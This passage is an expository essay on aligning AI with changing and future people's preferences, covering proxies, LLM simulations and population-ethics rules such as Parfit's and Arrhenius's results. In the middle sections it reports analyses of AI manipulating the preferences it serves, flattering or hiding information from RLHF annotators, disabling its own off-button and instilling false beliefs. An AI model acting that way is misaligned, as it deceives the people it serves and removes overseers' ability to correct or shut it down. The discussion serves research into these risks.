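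Baum compares a proxy to a trusted associate who votes for somebody unable to attend a meeting. The absent voter can give instructions beforehand and choose a different associate next time. People who do not exist yet can do neither, so designers must decide who speaks for them and how to find out what that proxy thinks. Baum considers these questions tractable because designers already face similar ones about living people, but the answers matter more when future people far outnumber the living. Suppose 90 per cent of the affected people are not yet alive and 70 per cent of today's residents favour the turbines. If one proxy estimates that 40 per cent of future residents will agree and another estimates 70 per cent, total support is 43 per cent on the first estimate and 70 per cent on the second, so the choice of proxy decides whether the turbines have a majority.

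Researchers in Japan have tested human proxies under the name Future Design. In a laboratory experiment published in 2017, Yoshio Kamijo, Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues had groups of three choose between an option that paid the group's members more and a sustainable option that paid them less but left more for later groups. In some groups, one member was asked to negotiate on behalf of later generations. These groups chose the sustainable option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for groups without such a member.

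This large effect shows only that a proxy can make a group more generous. Later groups in the game obviously wanted more money, so the proxy didn't have to estimate their preferences. A proxy in the valley has to work out whether people in eighty years will care more about farmland or about cheap power, and could argue forcefully for the wrong one. In 2015, the Japanese town of Yahaba tried the method on real planning by asking some residents to plan as though they were living in 2060. Nobody can compare their proposals with the views of actual residents until 2060, when those residents will have lived with whatever the town decided.

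A proxy's answer may also depend on the wording of the question. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment when its outcomes were described in terms of survival instead of mortality, although the probabilities were identical. A proxy might likewise respond differently to the same project if it is described as "a new lake" or as "flooded farmland".

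Giving proxies more time and information, in the spirit of CEV, may not help. Baum doubts that longer reflection reliably improves people's views. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful argument that having children can be bad but can never be good, and that humanity should therefore die out. A proxy persuaded by Benatar would recommend that the future residents they represent never exist. Reflecting in a group also carries risks, such as groupthink and favouritism towards the group's own members.

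### Language models as stand-ins

A language model can simulate thousands of residents at little cost. To test such simulations, researchers describe a real person to the model, ask it a survey question and compare its answer with the person's own. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. Because people do not always repeat their answers, the researchers surveyed the participants twice, two weeks apart. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the model predicted participants' answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced them two weeks later.

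A 2025 test was less encouraging. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran 19 studies comparing people with simulated versions of them, each built from extensive data about that person. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between real and simulated answers averaged only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The simulated answers also varied less than the real ones, which could hide minorities in the valley. Language models have improved greatly since both studies, so they may well be more accurate today.

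Researchers could calculate these figures only because they could ask the people themselves. Someone who will be born in eighty years has given no answers to compare with the model's. A designer could instead test the method on the past by training a model only on texts written before 1950, asking it what people would want in 2000, and checking its predictions against surveys from that year. A good result would show that the model could predict one past change in values, but the next century may not follow the same pattern.

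A simulated resident may also reflect the model's leanings more than the views of future residents. The 21 models in the five-country study by Meta leaned towards secular reasoning and individual autonomy, and future residents simulated by one of them might lean the same way whatever people in the valley come to believe. Simulating 10,000 residents instead of 100 would give the designer a more precise estimate of what the model predicts, but it would not correct this error, because all the simulated residents would share it.

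### Extrapolating from past changes in values

Kanwal and Tran also review research on how values change between generations. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that conditions early in life shape people's core values, and that a society's values change as younger generations replace older ones. If so, the values of young people now are some evidence of what most people will value later.

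Suppose half of the valley's residents are under 40. Among them, 70 per cent put farmland before cheap power, compared with 40 per cent of the older half, so overall support for farmland is 55 per cent. On Inglehart's account, that figure will rise towards 70 per cent as the older residents die, provided that later generations resemble today's young people. But people change as they age. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that older adults give more weight to emotional stability and close relationships. If today's young residents will think like their parents by the time they are 60, overall support will stay at 55 per cent. A single survey cannot distinguish these explanations of the age gap, although surveys repeated over several decades can.

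Even a correct theory of how values change may give different forecasts for different plans. International surveys link people's values to economic security and stable institutions, both of which a large public project can affect. Children who grow up in the new town with cheap power may come to value different things from children who grow up among farms. The AI therefore cannot settle on one forecast of what future residents will want and then use it to choose a plan.

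### When the AI shapes the preferences it serves

An AI can also change people's preferences much more directly than by building a dam. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this by representing a person's preferences at a given time as a reward function, which scores each action the AI might take. The AI's actions can change the reward function as well as the world. A person may therefore score the same action differently before and after it changes them, so the designer has to specify which scores count.

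Suppose an AI manages the valley for two generations. In each generation, it can either repair the houses or run a campaign that persuades people to expect less. Today's residents would score a generation of repairs at 3 and a generation of campaigning at 2. Children who grow up during a campaign are easier to please, and would score repairs at 6 and campaigning at 4. Children who grow up during repairs have the same standards as today's residents. The table shows the total score of each plan under three objectives.

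| Plan | Initial preferences: today's residents judge both periods | Current preferences: each generation judges its own period | Final preferences: the generation raised in the second period judges both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair, then repair | **6** | 6 | 6 |
| Repair, then campaign | 5 | 5 | **10** |
| Campaign, then repair | 5 | **8** | 5 |
| Campaign, then campaign | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The AI chooses a different plan under each objective. Under initial preferences, it never campaigns. Under current preferences, it campaigns first, losing one point, and then scores highly for repairing the houses of people who expect little. Under final preferences, it campaigns last, so that a contented generation judges everything that happened. An AI that could create new minds might create ones that are easy to satisfy.

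Nobody in this example wants the campaign, since even the easily pleased generation would give 12 points to repairs in both periods and at most 10 to any other plan. Carroll and colleagues note that maximising current scores can lead an AI to reject a policy that is best under every reward function. Here the designer could prevent this by putting both sets of scores on a common scale from 0 to 1, as relative utilitarianism does. Repairs in both periods would then score highest under all three objectives.

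A common scale does not settle cases where influence reverses what people want. In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob does not want an AI to show him conspiracy theories, but he would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Bob now scores each round without conspiracy theories at 10 and each round with them at −100. If converted, he would score these at −100 and 100. An AI that maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at the time of each round leaves him alone if it plans for two rounds, but converts him if it plans for three, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than 30. An AI that instead scores every round by Bob's final preferences converts him even if it plans for only one round. On a common scale, converting Bob and leaving him alone would tie under his final preferences.

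Initial preferences seem safer in Bob's case, but they can trap people. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist, an AI serving his initial preferences would try to keep him one, even if he later changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, although he would hate being one. An AI that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. In the valley, serving initial preferences would let today's residents decide everything for their descendants.

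The same scores can also apply to influence that many people would welcome. Diana is tired and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but she is glad of the nudges once she is energised. Carroll and colleagues give her the same numbers as Bob. Someone who approves of the nudges but objects to the conspiracy theories must rely on something other than the numbers, such as a view about which kinds of influence are legitimate.

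Planning further ahead can increase an AI's incentive to influence what people want. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple setting in which an AI can permanently move people from one reward function to another. If the change raises the long-run average score above anything possible without it, an AI that maximises current scores will make the change whenever it plans far enough ahead. A small gain every year eventually outweighs even a large initial loss. An AI planning for a dam that lasts a century would have plenty of time to recover such a loss.

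Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either rewards influence people may not want or is too cautious to be much use. An AI could judge its actions by the preferences people would have developed without it, but it would have to forecast those preferences and would still push the reluctant poet into poetry. Another objective permits a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function that could arise. For Bob and Diana, only doing nothing passes this test. In the valley, doing nothing leaves the coal plant running, so a single possible outlook that favours coal would block both the turbines and the dam.

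### Long-term effects of today's systems

Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary RLHF to judging by final preferences, because annotators rate an output after it may already have influenced them. A language model can therefore raise its score by flattering annotators or hiding information from them.

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that developers who train models on users' immediate satisfaction ignore how months or years of use affect people. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI use first raised productivity and then gradually eroded expertise. Other research they review suggests that sycophantic AI can make people less willing to repair a relationship after a conflict. Someone used to an AI companion that never disagrees may rate it highly partly because other people now seem like hard work. Denton and colleagues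 stress that training for satisfaction is not the only cause of such effects.

Denton and colleagues propose training models for long-term well-being. Looking further ahead would expose some harms. Carroll and colleagues show this with clickbait, which brings a system more clicks today but less trust later. But a longer horizon would also make it worthwhile for a system to influence people slowly, so the change in what developers measure may matter more. Denton and colleagues count critical thinking, human relationships, emotional health and a sense of agency as parts of well-being, and a decline in any of these would be a loss even if users had come to like it. This prevents an AI from succeeding just by making people content, but it relies on today's view of a good life, which future residents might not share.

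Kanwal and Tran want developers to govern how preferences develop instead of treating them as fixed targets. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. An AI may serve one kind of preference while weakening another, for instance when it satisfies a user's wish for distraction and so undermines a long-held plan. Kanwal and Tran would require changes in preferences to be coherent, well informed, protected from manipulation, and endorsed by people on reflection. The last requirement raises the problem of final preferences again, since the people who endorse a change may themselves be products of it. For example, a generation that has learned to expect little could sincerely approve of its upbringing.

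### Protecting options instead of estimating preferences

An AI might avoid some of these difficulties by leaving people able to pursue whatever they turn out to want. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI that increases human power, meaning people's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. The AI does not estimate which goals people actually have.

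A goal here is a set of outcomes that somebody might want. For each goal, the AI estimates the probability V that the person would achieve it if they tried, allowing for mistakes, habits and what other people are likely to do. It then squares these probabilities and adds them up:

X = V₁² + V₂² + V₃² + …

X is roughly the number of goals that the person can reliably choose between. Someone who can achieve either of two goals for certain has an X of 2. Someone who has a 50 per cent chance of achieving whichever of four goals they choose has an X of only 1, because squaring the probabilities favours reliable options.

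The AI combines people's values of X by adding up 1/X for everyone, and it tries to keep the total low. Suppose two villagers can each choose between two goals, so the total is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the AI leaves one villager with a single goal, that villager alone contributes 1, so the total stays above 1 however many goals the other gains. Heitzig and Potham chose this formula partly to protect a person's last remaining choice.

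The protection weakens as the group grows. Three villagers with two goals each have a total of 1.5. If one loses their choice while the other two gain three goals each, the total falls to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4, which the AI counts as an improvement. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a more general version from a set of axioms. It replaces 1/X with 1/X^ξ, where a larger ξ gives more protection to people with few options. If everyone starts with two goals, no gain to k other people can justify taking away one person's last choice as long as:

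k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

The protection therefore requires a ξ of about 10 in a valley of 1,000 people and about 13.3 in one of 10,000, so a designer who wants to guarantee everyone's last choice must know how many people there are.

Each person also adds a positive amount to the total, and a higher total is worse. Every child born in the new town therefore makes it worse, however many options the child has and even if nobody else loses any. Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics and with deciding who counts as human when an AI applies the objective on a large scale. Their objective also gives less weight to future power. With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, a year a century away counts for about 37 per cent as much as this year.

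Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version on a small grid with one simulated robot and one simulated person. A locked door stood between the person and part of the grid, and every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without estimating which square the person wanted to reach. This supports the idea that an AI can be useful without knowing people's goals. But the test involved only one person, so it could not show how the AI weighs one person's options against another's.

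Their mathematical analysis of other simple cases gives mixed results. If people give the wrong command 10 per cent of the time, the AI asks for confirmation once before acting. It usually lets people pause it, but it would generally disable a button that destroyed it, because pressing the button would permanently deprive people of its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them achieve more goals. An AI can therefore have a reason to manipulate people even when its objective doesn't refer to what they currently want.

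### Options also need weights

Counting options requires a list of possible goals, and how a designer divides that list can decide the result. Suppose a future resident could farm in the valley if the government builds the turbines, or live in any of 100 flats in the new town if it builds the dam. If the AI lists each flat as a separate goal, the resident's X is 100 under the dam and 1 under the turbines. If it lists "living in a flat" as one goal, X is 1 under both plans. The near-duplicate answers that changed the Borda ranking caused the same kind of problem.

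Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that designers could distort the measure by describing some goals more broadly than others or listing more variations of them. They suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list. But the result then depends on how finely the AI's model divides those states. If the model distinguishes the flats by the view from each window but treats all farms alike, the measure would again favour the dam.

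A designer could instead give more weight to goals that people are more likely to have. Heitzig and Potham mention this as a possible compromise, in which the AI starts with no knowledge of people's goals and learns about them over time. That could work for today's residents, whose behaviour the AI can observe. For people not yet born, the designer would have to get the weights from proxies, simulations or forecasts.

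## When the choice changes how many people exist

A proxy can represent the children of the new town, but the government also has to decide whether there will be any such children. The choice of plan affects who will live in the valley a century from now, and the dam would also change how many.

### The non-identity problem

Parfit (1984) points out in *The Non-Identity Problem* that if your parents had conceived a month earlier or later, they would have had a different child. A large public project affects whom people marry and when they have children, and these effects spread with each generation. Parfit thinks that after a century or two, a community might contain nobody who would have been born under a different policy. He asks how many people today could truly say they would exist if nobody had invented railways and cars.

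Suppose the coal plant makes today's residents slightly better off but leaves the valley's soil poor for centuries. The people of 2250 would have a welfare of 3 each under coal and 6 under the turbines. Lives at 3 are still worth living, and the people who live them would never have existed if the government had built the turbines. Coal therefore makes nobody who ever lives worse off, yet it seems clearly the worse choice for the long run. Parfit calls this the non-identity problem. In his small-scale example, a 14-year-old girl has a child now instead of waiting several years. The child has a bad start but a life worth living, and if the girl had waited, she would have had a different child.

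In a same-number choice, the options lead to different people but equally many of them, while in a different-number choice the number of people also differs. Choosing between coal and turbines is a same-number choice if 1,000 people would live in the valley in 2250 either way. Adding the dam as an option makes it a different-number choice, because the dam comes with a new town.

When the same number of people will exist whichever option is chosen, Parfit proposes that the outcome in which people are worse off is worse, whoever they are. An AI can apply this by comparing welfare levels without identifying who has them, so 1,000 people at welfare level 6 is better than 1,000 people at level 3. The principle doesn't cover the dam, because that choice changes how many people exist.

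Some philosophers reject even this because they think an outcome cannot be worse if it is worse for no one. Parfit (2017) calls this a narrow principle in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*. Others think there are reasons against coal, but weaker ones than if it harmed particular people. David Boonin agrees that such outcomes are worse but denies that choosing them is wrong, just as most people think it is not wrong to keep a small sum that could have saved a distant child. Parfit replies that it is wrong to make things much worse when an alternative would be worse for nobody and has no other moral flaw. This reply does not settle the valley's case, because the turbines would leave today's residents somewhat worse off. Boonin's distinction is also of little use to an AI that simply picks the highest-scoring outcome.

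### Why the Pareto principle gives no answer

The Pareto principle and Harsanyi's theorem both rely on comparing how each person fares under two options. A child who exists only if the government builds the dam has no level of welfare if it builds the turbines instead. A designer who enters 0 for the missing value is making a substantive moral choice, because this makes creating a life at 1 exactly as valuable as raising an existing person from 0 to 1.

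Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2003), in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, consider it meaningless to ask how good a prospect is for someone unless that person exists in all its possible outcomes. They therefore apply Harsanyi's conditions only where the same people exist whatever happens. This supports adding up utilities within each fixed group of people, but they need further axioms to compare populations of different sizes, such as 1,000 and 2,000 people.

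In *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023) get further with a condition that covers only people certain to exist and never compares a life with non-existence. From this and other axioms, they derive a family of additive rules that includes the total rule. But they also assume that any two known outcomes can be ranked, even if they contain different numbers of people. Someone could deny this and leave the dam and the turbines unranked. Gustafsson and colleagues object that cutting emissions would then be no better than letting temperatures rise sharply, since different people would exist in each case.

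### Four rules and a ten-person example

To rank populations of different sizes, an AI needs a rule for valuing an additional life. In the formulas below, V is the value of an outcome, n is the number of people who ever live in it, and u₁ to uₙ are their welfare levels. A life with welfare 0 is neutral, meaning it is as good for the person as a life with nothing good or bad in it.

- Total rule: V = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ
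- Average rule: V = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n
- Critical-level rule: V = (u₁ − c) + (u₂ − c) + … + (uₙ − c), where c is a fixed threshold
- Variable-value rule: V = g(n) × average welfare, where g(n) grows with the population but never passes a certain limit

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a variable-value rule in 1989 with g(n) = 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹, where k lies between 0 and 1. If k is 0.9, each extra person adds nine tenths as much to g as the person before, and g never reaches 10. The rule behaves like the total rule in small populations and like the average rule in large ones. In *Foundations of Utilitarianism under Risk and Variable Population*, Spears and Zuber (2021) derive a more general critical-level rule from new sets of axioms. Their rule can give extra weight to people with low welfare and also covers people who have only a chance of existing.

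*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2022) compares such rules using an example with ten billion people, which also works with ten. Suppose ten people have a welfare of 1 and nobody else will ever live unless the AI acts. Option X leaves the ten at 1 and adds 100 people at 1.5. Option Y raises the ten to 2 and adds nobody.

| Rule | Do nothing | Y | X | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
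| Total | 10 | 20 | 160 | X |
| Average | 1 | 2 | 1.45 | Y |
| Critical-level, c = 1.6 | −6 | 4 | −16 | Y |
| Variable-value, k = 0.8 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 7.3 | Y |
| Variable-value, k = 0.9 | 6.5 | 13.0 | 14.5 | X |

Under the total rule, seven extra people would be enough to make X better than Y. Under the average rule, no number of extra people would be enough, because the average in X can never reach 1.5. The critical-level rule with c at 1.6 makes X worse than doing nothing, since each new person subtracts 0.1, but it would rank X above Y if c were below 1.4. The variable-value rule ranks X above Y only when k is above about 0.88. A designer cannot work out what c or k should be from facts about the 110 people.

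Moving the zero of the welfare scale does not affect how the total rule ranks options for a fixed group, but it can change the ranking when the options create different numbers of people. In the ten-person example, subtracting 1.6 from everyone's score turns the total rule into the critical-level rule and moves X from first place to last. An AI that uses the total rule must therefore know which lives are neutral, as well as how many people each option would create. The average rule does not need the zero, because the subtraction lowers every average by the same amount.

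The person-affecting view has no formula of this kind. On the narrow version, Y is better than X because the ten are better off under Y, and never existing is not worse for the other 100. Adding the 100 is neither better nor worse than doing nothing. *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) describes a version that counts only people who exist when the decision is made. This version also favours Y, but an AI that followed it would ignore everyone not yet born, including people who will exist under every plan.

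### The repugnant conclusion

Under the total rule, adding enough people can make up for any loss in quality of life, as long as their lives are still worth living. A thousand people with excellent lives, at a welfare of 100 each, have a total of 100,000. Slightly more than a million people at 0.1 have a higher total, so the rule ranks their world higher. In general, for any population of people with excellent lives, the rule ranks some much larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living as better, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion.

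In a harsher variant, the second world also contains a thousand people in agony, at −100 each. The total rule still ranks it above the world of a thousand excellent lives if it has slightly more than two million people at 0.1. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, calls this the very repugnant conclusion. The total rule implies it however many people suffer and however badly, provided enough others have lives at 0.1.

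The other three rules avoid the original conclusion. With k at 0.9, for example, Ng's rule gives the thousand excellent lives a value of about 1,000 and gives any number of lives at 0.1 a value of no more than 1. The critical-level rule gives a negative value to every life below the threshold. But enough lives just above the threshold can still outweigh any number of excellent lives, so a designer who sets c at 1.6 must accept that a vast population at 1.7 can be better than the thousand excellent lives.

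### The sadistic conclusion

Avoiding the repugnant conclusion in these ways can favour creating a few miserable people over creating many people with lives worth living. Suppose the AI must add people to the original ten and uses a critical level of 1.6. Adding 100 people at 1.5 lowers the value of the outcome by 10. Adding three people at −1, whose lives are worse than nothing, lowers it by only 7.8, so the rule favours adding the three. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, calls this kind of result the sadistic conclusion.

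The average rule also leads to it. Once option Y has raised the ten to 2, adding 100 people at 1.5 reduces the average to 1.55, while adding one person at −1 reduces it only to 1.73. In a world where everyone is miserable, adding more miserable people even counts as an improvement under the average rule if they would suffer slightly less than the others. In very small groups, Ng's rule can also rank adding a person with negative welfare above adding people with positive welfare. In an example from Arrhenius with k at 0.9, one person has a welfare of 100. Adding two people at 1 gives a value of about 92, and adding one person at −1 gives about 94.

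The critical-level rule can also rank a larger and happier population below a smaller one. Suppose option X also raised the original ten to 1.5, so that all 110 people were at 1.5. Everyone would be equally well off, and better off than under doing nothing, but the value would fall from −6 to −11. Lowering the threshold makes such cases less common, and a threshold of 0 eliminates them. But with a threshold of 0, the rule is the total rule, which leads to the repugnant conclusion again.

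### Happy and miserable lives

The person-affecting view appeals to people who think that nobody has to create people just because they would be happy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's version, that people are in favour of "making people happy" but neutral about "making happy people".

Few people who are neutral about creating happy people are also neutral about creating miserable ones. If the new town's children would all live in agony, most would see that as a strong reason not to build it. This combination of judgments is usually called the asymmetry. The total rule conflicts with it, because under that rule a new life at 5 counts in favor of an outcome exactly as much as a new life at −5 counts against one.

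The asymmetry is hard to explain under the narrow principle. If a happy life is no better for someone than never existing, it is hard to see how a miserable life could be worse for them than never existing. A defender can answer that agony is bad for the person who suffers it, even without a comparison to never existing. But happiness is good for a person in the same sense, so the defender still has to explain why it does not count in favour of creating that person.

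A designer could build the asymmetry into the objective. Suppose the new town would have 1,000 children, 990 at 5 and ten at −1. If happy lives count for nothing, the children contribute −10, and the AI has a reason not to build the town. Almost any large population will include a few miserable people, so this objective would count against nearly every future generation. In a milder version, happy lives can cancel out miserable ones but add nothing more. The children then contribute 0, and the AI has no reason for or against creating them.

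Neutrality is also hard to express as a single score. If adding 100 people at 1.5 is exactly as good as doing nothing, and so is adding the same 100 people at 1.2, then all three options must have the same score. But the people are better off at 1.5 than at 1.2, so the scores for those two options should differ.

### Arrhenius's theorem

A better formula cannot avoid all these results, because even a few modest demands conflict. Suppose a thousand people have welfare of 100, and we add a million at 0.1 without affecting the first thousand. If adding people with lives worth living never makes things worse, the new outcome is no worse than the first. Its average welfare is just under 0.2, so giving everyone exactly 0.2 instead would raise both the total and the average and make everyone equal. If that is an improvement, then about a million people at 0.2 are better than a thousand at 100, which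 is the repugnant conclusion.

Many philosophers respond by denying that adding worthwhile lives never makes things worse. Arrhenius proved that this is not enough. His theorem of 2000 concerns rules that can rank any two populations using only people's welfare, and whose rankings never form a cycle. It shows that no such rule meets all six of these conditions:

- Dominance: if two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
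- Addition: if it is bad to add some people who are worse off than the existing population, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are worse off still.
- Minimal priority: for some number of people, adding that many with very high welfare and one with slightly negative welfare is at least as good as adding the same total number with very low positive welfare.
- The rule avoids the repugnant conclusion.
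- The rule avoids the sadistic conclusion.
- The rule never ranks an unequal population above an equal one of the same size with a higher average.

The proof builds five populations around a group of very happy people, using four low but positive levels of welfare, from level 1 up to level 4:

1. The happy group and a huge crowd at level 3.
2. The happy group and a smaller crowd at level 4.
3. The happy group, many more very happy people and one slightly miserable person.
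4. The same as the third, but with a huge crowd at level 1 in place of the miserable person.
5. As many people as in the fourth, all at level 2.

Each population is at least as good as the one before. The first step needs the longest argument. If the crowd in the first population is large enough, the average falls below level 4, so an equal population of the same size at level 4 is at least as good. Avoiding the repugnant conclusion lets us choose a happy group that no population of barely worthwhile lives beats. The happy group alone is then at least as good as that equal population, so adding the huge crowd to it is no improvement. By the addition condition, adding the smaller and better-off crowd must be at least as good as adding the huge one.

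Minimal priority implies that the third population is at least as good as the second. Avoiding the sadistic conclusion implies that the fourth is at least as good as the third, and the condition about equality implies that the fifth is at least as good as the fourth. So the fifth should be at least as good as the first. But the first and fifth are the same size and everyone in the first is better off, so dominance implies that the first is better, which is a contradiction.

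Anyone who chooses a rule therefore has to give up at least one of the conditions:

| Rule | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|
| Total | Avoiding the repugnant conclusion |
| Average | Avoiding the sadistic conclusion |
| Critical-level with a positive threshold | Avoiding the sadistic conclusion |
| Ng's variable-value rule | Avoiding the sadistic conclusion |
| Sider's variable-value rule | Never ranking an unequal population above a better-off equal one |
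| Maximin | Minimal priority |
| Narrow person-affecting view | Dominance, when the populations contain different people |

Theodore Sider's rule, which he did not endorse, ranks people with positive welfare from best off to worst off and gives each person less weight than the one above. If each weight is half the one before, two people at 10 score 10 + 5 = 15. One person at 12 and another at 7 score 12 + 3.5 = 15.5, although their total welfare is lower and less equally shared. Maximin fails because a single person with slightly negative welfare outweighs any number of excellent lives.

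One could also give up the assumption that every pair of populations can be ranked. Arrhenius concedes that his proof would then fail, but doubts that someone who cares only about welfare, and can compare it between people, has any reason to leave populations unranked. One could instead let the rankings form cycles. Arrhenius replies that the theorems can be restated in terms of what one ought to choose, and that in some situations every option is then forbidden.

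Supporters of the total rule may reply that they accept the repugnant conclusion. The theorem that Arrhenius published in 2011 replaces the ban on it with a weaker condition that rules out the very repugnant conclusion. The total rule violates this condition too. Unlike the conflict in Arrow's impossibility result, this one remains even if the AI knows everything about everyone's welfare.

### Does a rule have to avoid the repugnant conclusion?

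In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), a group of 29 philosophers and economists, argued that research had given the repugnant conclusion too much attention. They agreed that implying the conclusion is not enough to make a theory inadequate, and that the theory's other properties may prove decisive. They also agreed that the conclusion gives no reason to doubt ethics as a whole. They did not endorse the conclusion or the total rule, and the group included Ng, whose own rule avoids the conclusion.

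The signatories had different reasons. Some distrust the intuition behind the objection because people cannot grasp very large numbers, or because people imagine lives "barely worth living" as worse than they are. Some read the impossibility theorems as arguments for accepting the conclusion. Others point out that the enormous population it requires may never be a real option.

Barrington's *Superiority Discounting Implies the Preposterous Conclusion* discusses a further argument for the repugnant conclusion, by Jacob Nebel. For one person, a guaranteed mediocre life seems better than a tiny enough chance of a great one. Nebel shows that this judgment about one person, combined with some other plausible assumptions, leads to the repugnant conclusion.

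The joint statement summarises arguments that deserve their own answers, even if its long list of signatures looks like an appeal to authority. Distrust of large numbers cannot explain away every objection to the rival rules, since Ng's rule leads to the sadistic conclusion in a group of two or three people. That distrust also does not remove the conflict in the 2011 theorem. The point about unrealistic populations is less reassuring for an AI that could create huge numbers of digital minds.

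Zuber and colleagues note that Parfit later called his earlier reasoning a mistake, because an implausible conclusion is not enough to defeat a strong argument. But in the 2017 paper he still hoped to avoid the repugnant conclusion with a "wide" person-affecting principle, which can count being brought into existence as a benefit.

A designer may not always have to settle the dispute. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, suggest that all the rival rules might support the same climate policy. Similar agreement is possible in a modified version of the ten-person example, where an option raises the ten to 2 and adds 100 people at 2.5. All four rules would rank this option above Y, and it would be no worse than Y under the narrow person-affecting view.

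## People the choice does not affect

The ten-person example assumed that nobody else had ever lived, but any real plan adds to a world that already contains other people. What the government builds cannot change the lives of the farmers who worked the valley in the Bronze Age, and it will not affect most people on other continents. Some rules let an AI leave these people out of its calculation, while others require it to know how many there are and how well their lives go.

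### Separability

Suppose X and Y are the groups of people that two options would produce, and Z is a background population that exists with the same welfare either way. Tarsney and Thomas call a rule separable if this holds for every X, Y and Z:

X and Z together are better than Y and Z together if and only if X is better than Y

The total and critical-level rules are separable because Z adds the same amount to both sides. Prioritarian rules are also separable. They adjust each person's welfare before adding it up, so that a gain counts for more if it goes to someone badly off.

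The average rule is not separable. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, show this with a parent who has a disabled child and must choose how to use some resources. If the parent spends them on the child, the parent has a welfare of 6 and the child 5. If the parent instead has a second child and spends them there, the parent has 6, the first child 0 and the second child 6. The only other person who ever lives is Euclid, who is long dead. If Euclid's welfare was 4, helping the first child gives the higher average, 5 rather than 4. If it was −10, having a second child gives the higher average, 1/2 rather than 1/3. To apply the average rule, the parent would therefore have to find out whether Euclid had a good life. The total rule is separable, and it favours having the second child whatever Euclid's life was like. Many people find that answer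 wrong, so a separable rule can still be unattractive.

Blackorby and colleagues defend existence independence, the condition that the ranking of two options must not depend on the existence or welfare of people who are equally well off under both. A weaker condition, utility independence, allows the ranking to depend on the number of such people but not on their welfare. An AI whose rule met only the weaker condition would still need a count of everyone who ever lives. The average rule fails both conditions, so an AI using it would need to know these people's welfare levels as well as the count.

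Maximin fails in another way. If the worst-off person of all time died in an ancient silver mine, every plan for the valley has the same minimum, so maximin ranks them all equally.

Blackorby and colleagues also give a practical reason for existence independence: data on the long dead and on unaffected people in the far future are very hard to get. They imagine humans who settle a distant planet and permanently lose contact with Earth. Under a rule that satisfies existence independence, the colonists can make decisions without knowing whether anyone is still alive on Earth. The valley's AI could likewise ignore everyone the plans do not affect, though it would still have to work out who is affected.

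### The dead and the people next door

The best-known argument for separability comes from Jefferson McMahan in 1981 and from Parfit, who made ancient Egyptians the standard example. Suppose a couple could have a child with a welfare of 5. Under the average rule, the child makes the world better if everyone else who ever lives averages 4, and worse if they average 6. Whether the couple should have the child would therefore depend partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, which seems absurd.

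The philosopher Kalle Grill proposed averaging welfare within each generation and adding up the averages, so that the welfare of ancient Egyptians makes no difference to the value of a birth today. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, reply that the same problem remains within a generation. A woman in ancient Mesoamerica would have had to consider the welfare of Egyptians born in the same years, whom she could never hear of. They also show that Grill's rule can favor a change that makes everyone worse off. Suppose one generation contains two people with welfare 31 and 21, and the next contains one person with welfare 11. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. Now suppose the person at 21 is born a generation later and everyone loses one unit. The first generation has one person at 30 and the second has people at 20 and 10, so the averages are 30 and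 15, which add up to 45.

Egalitarians can accept that the Egyptians are irrelevant without accepting full separability. On one egalitarian view, inequality is bad between people who stand in certain relations, such as trading with each other or belonging to the same political community. If the new town's children would be much poorer than their neighbours across the river, that could count against building it, even though the neighbours' welfare would not change. Tarsney and colleagues grant that this is not implausible in the way the Egyptian case is. An AI that followed this view would need data on everyone connected to the people it affects, which is more than a separable rule requires but much less than a record of all history.

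This position is hard to turn into a rule because the relations between people overlap, so an AI cannot divide them into separate communities and measure inequality inside each one. For example, the new town trades with the valley and the valley trades with the coast, but the town may have no dealings with the coast.

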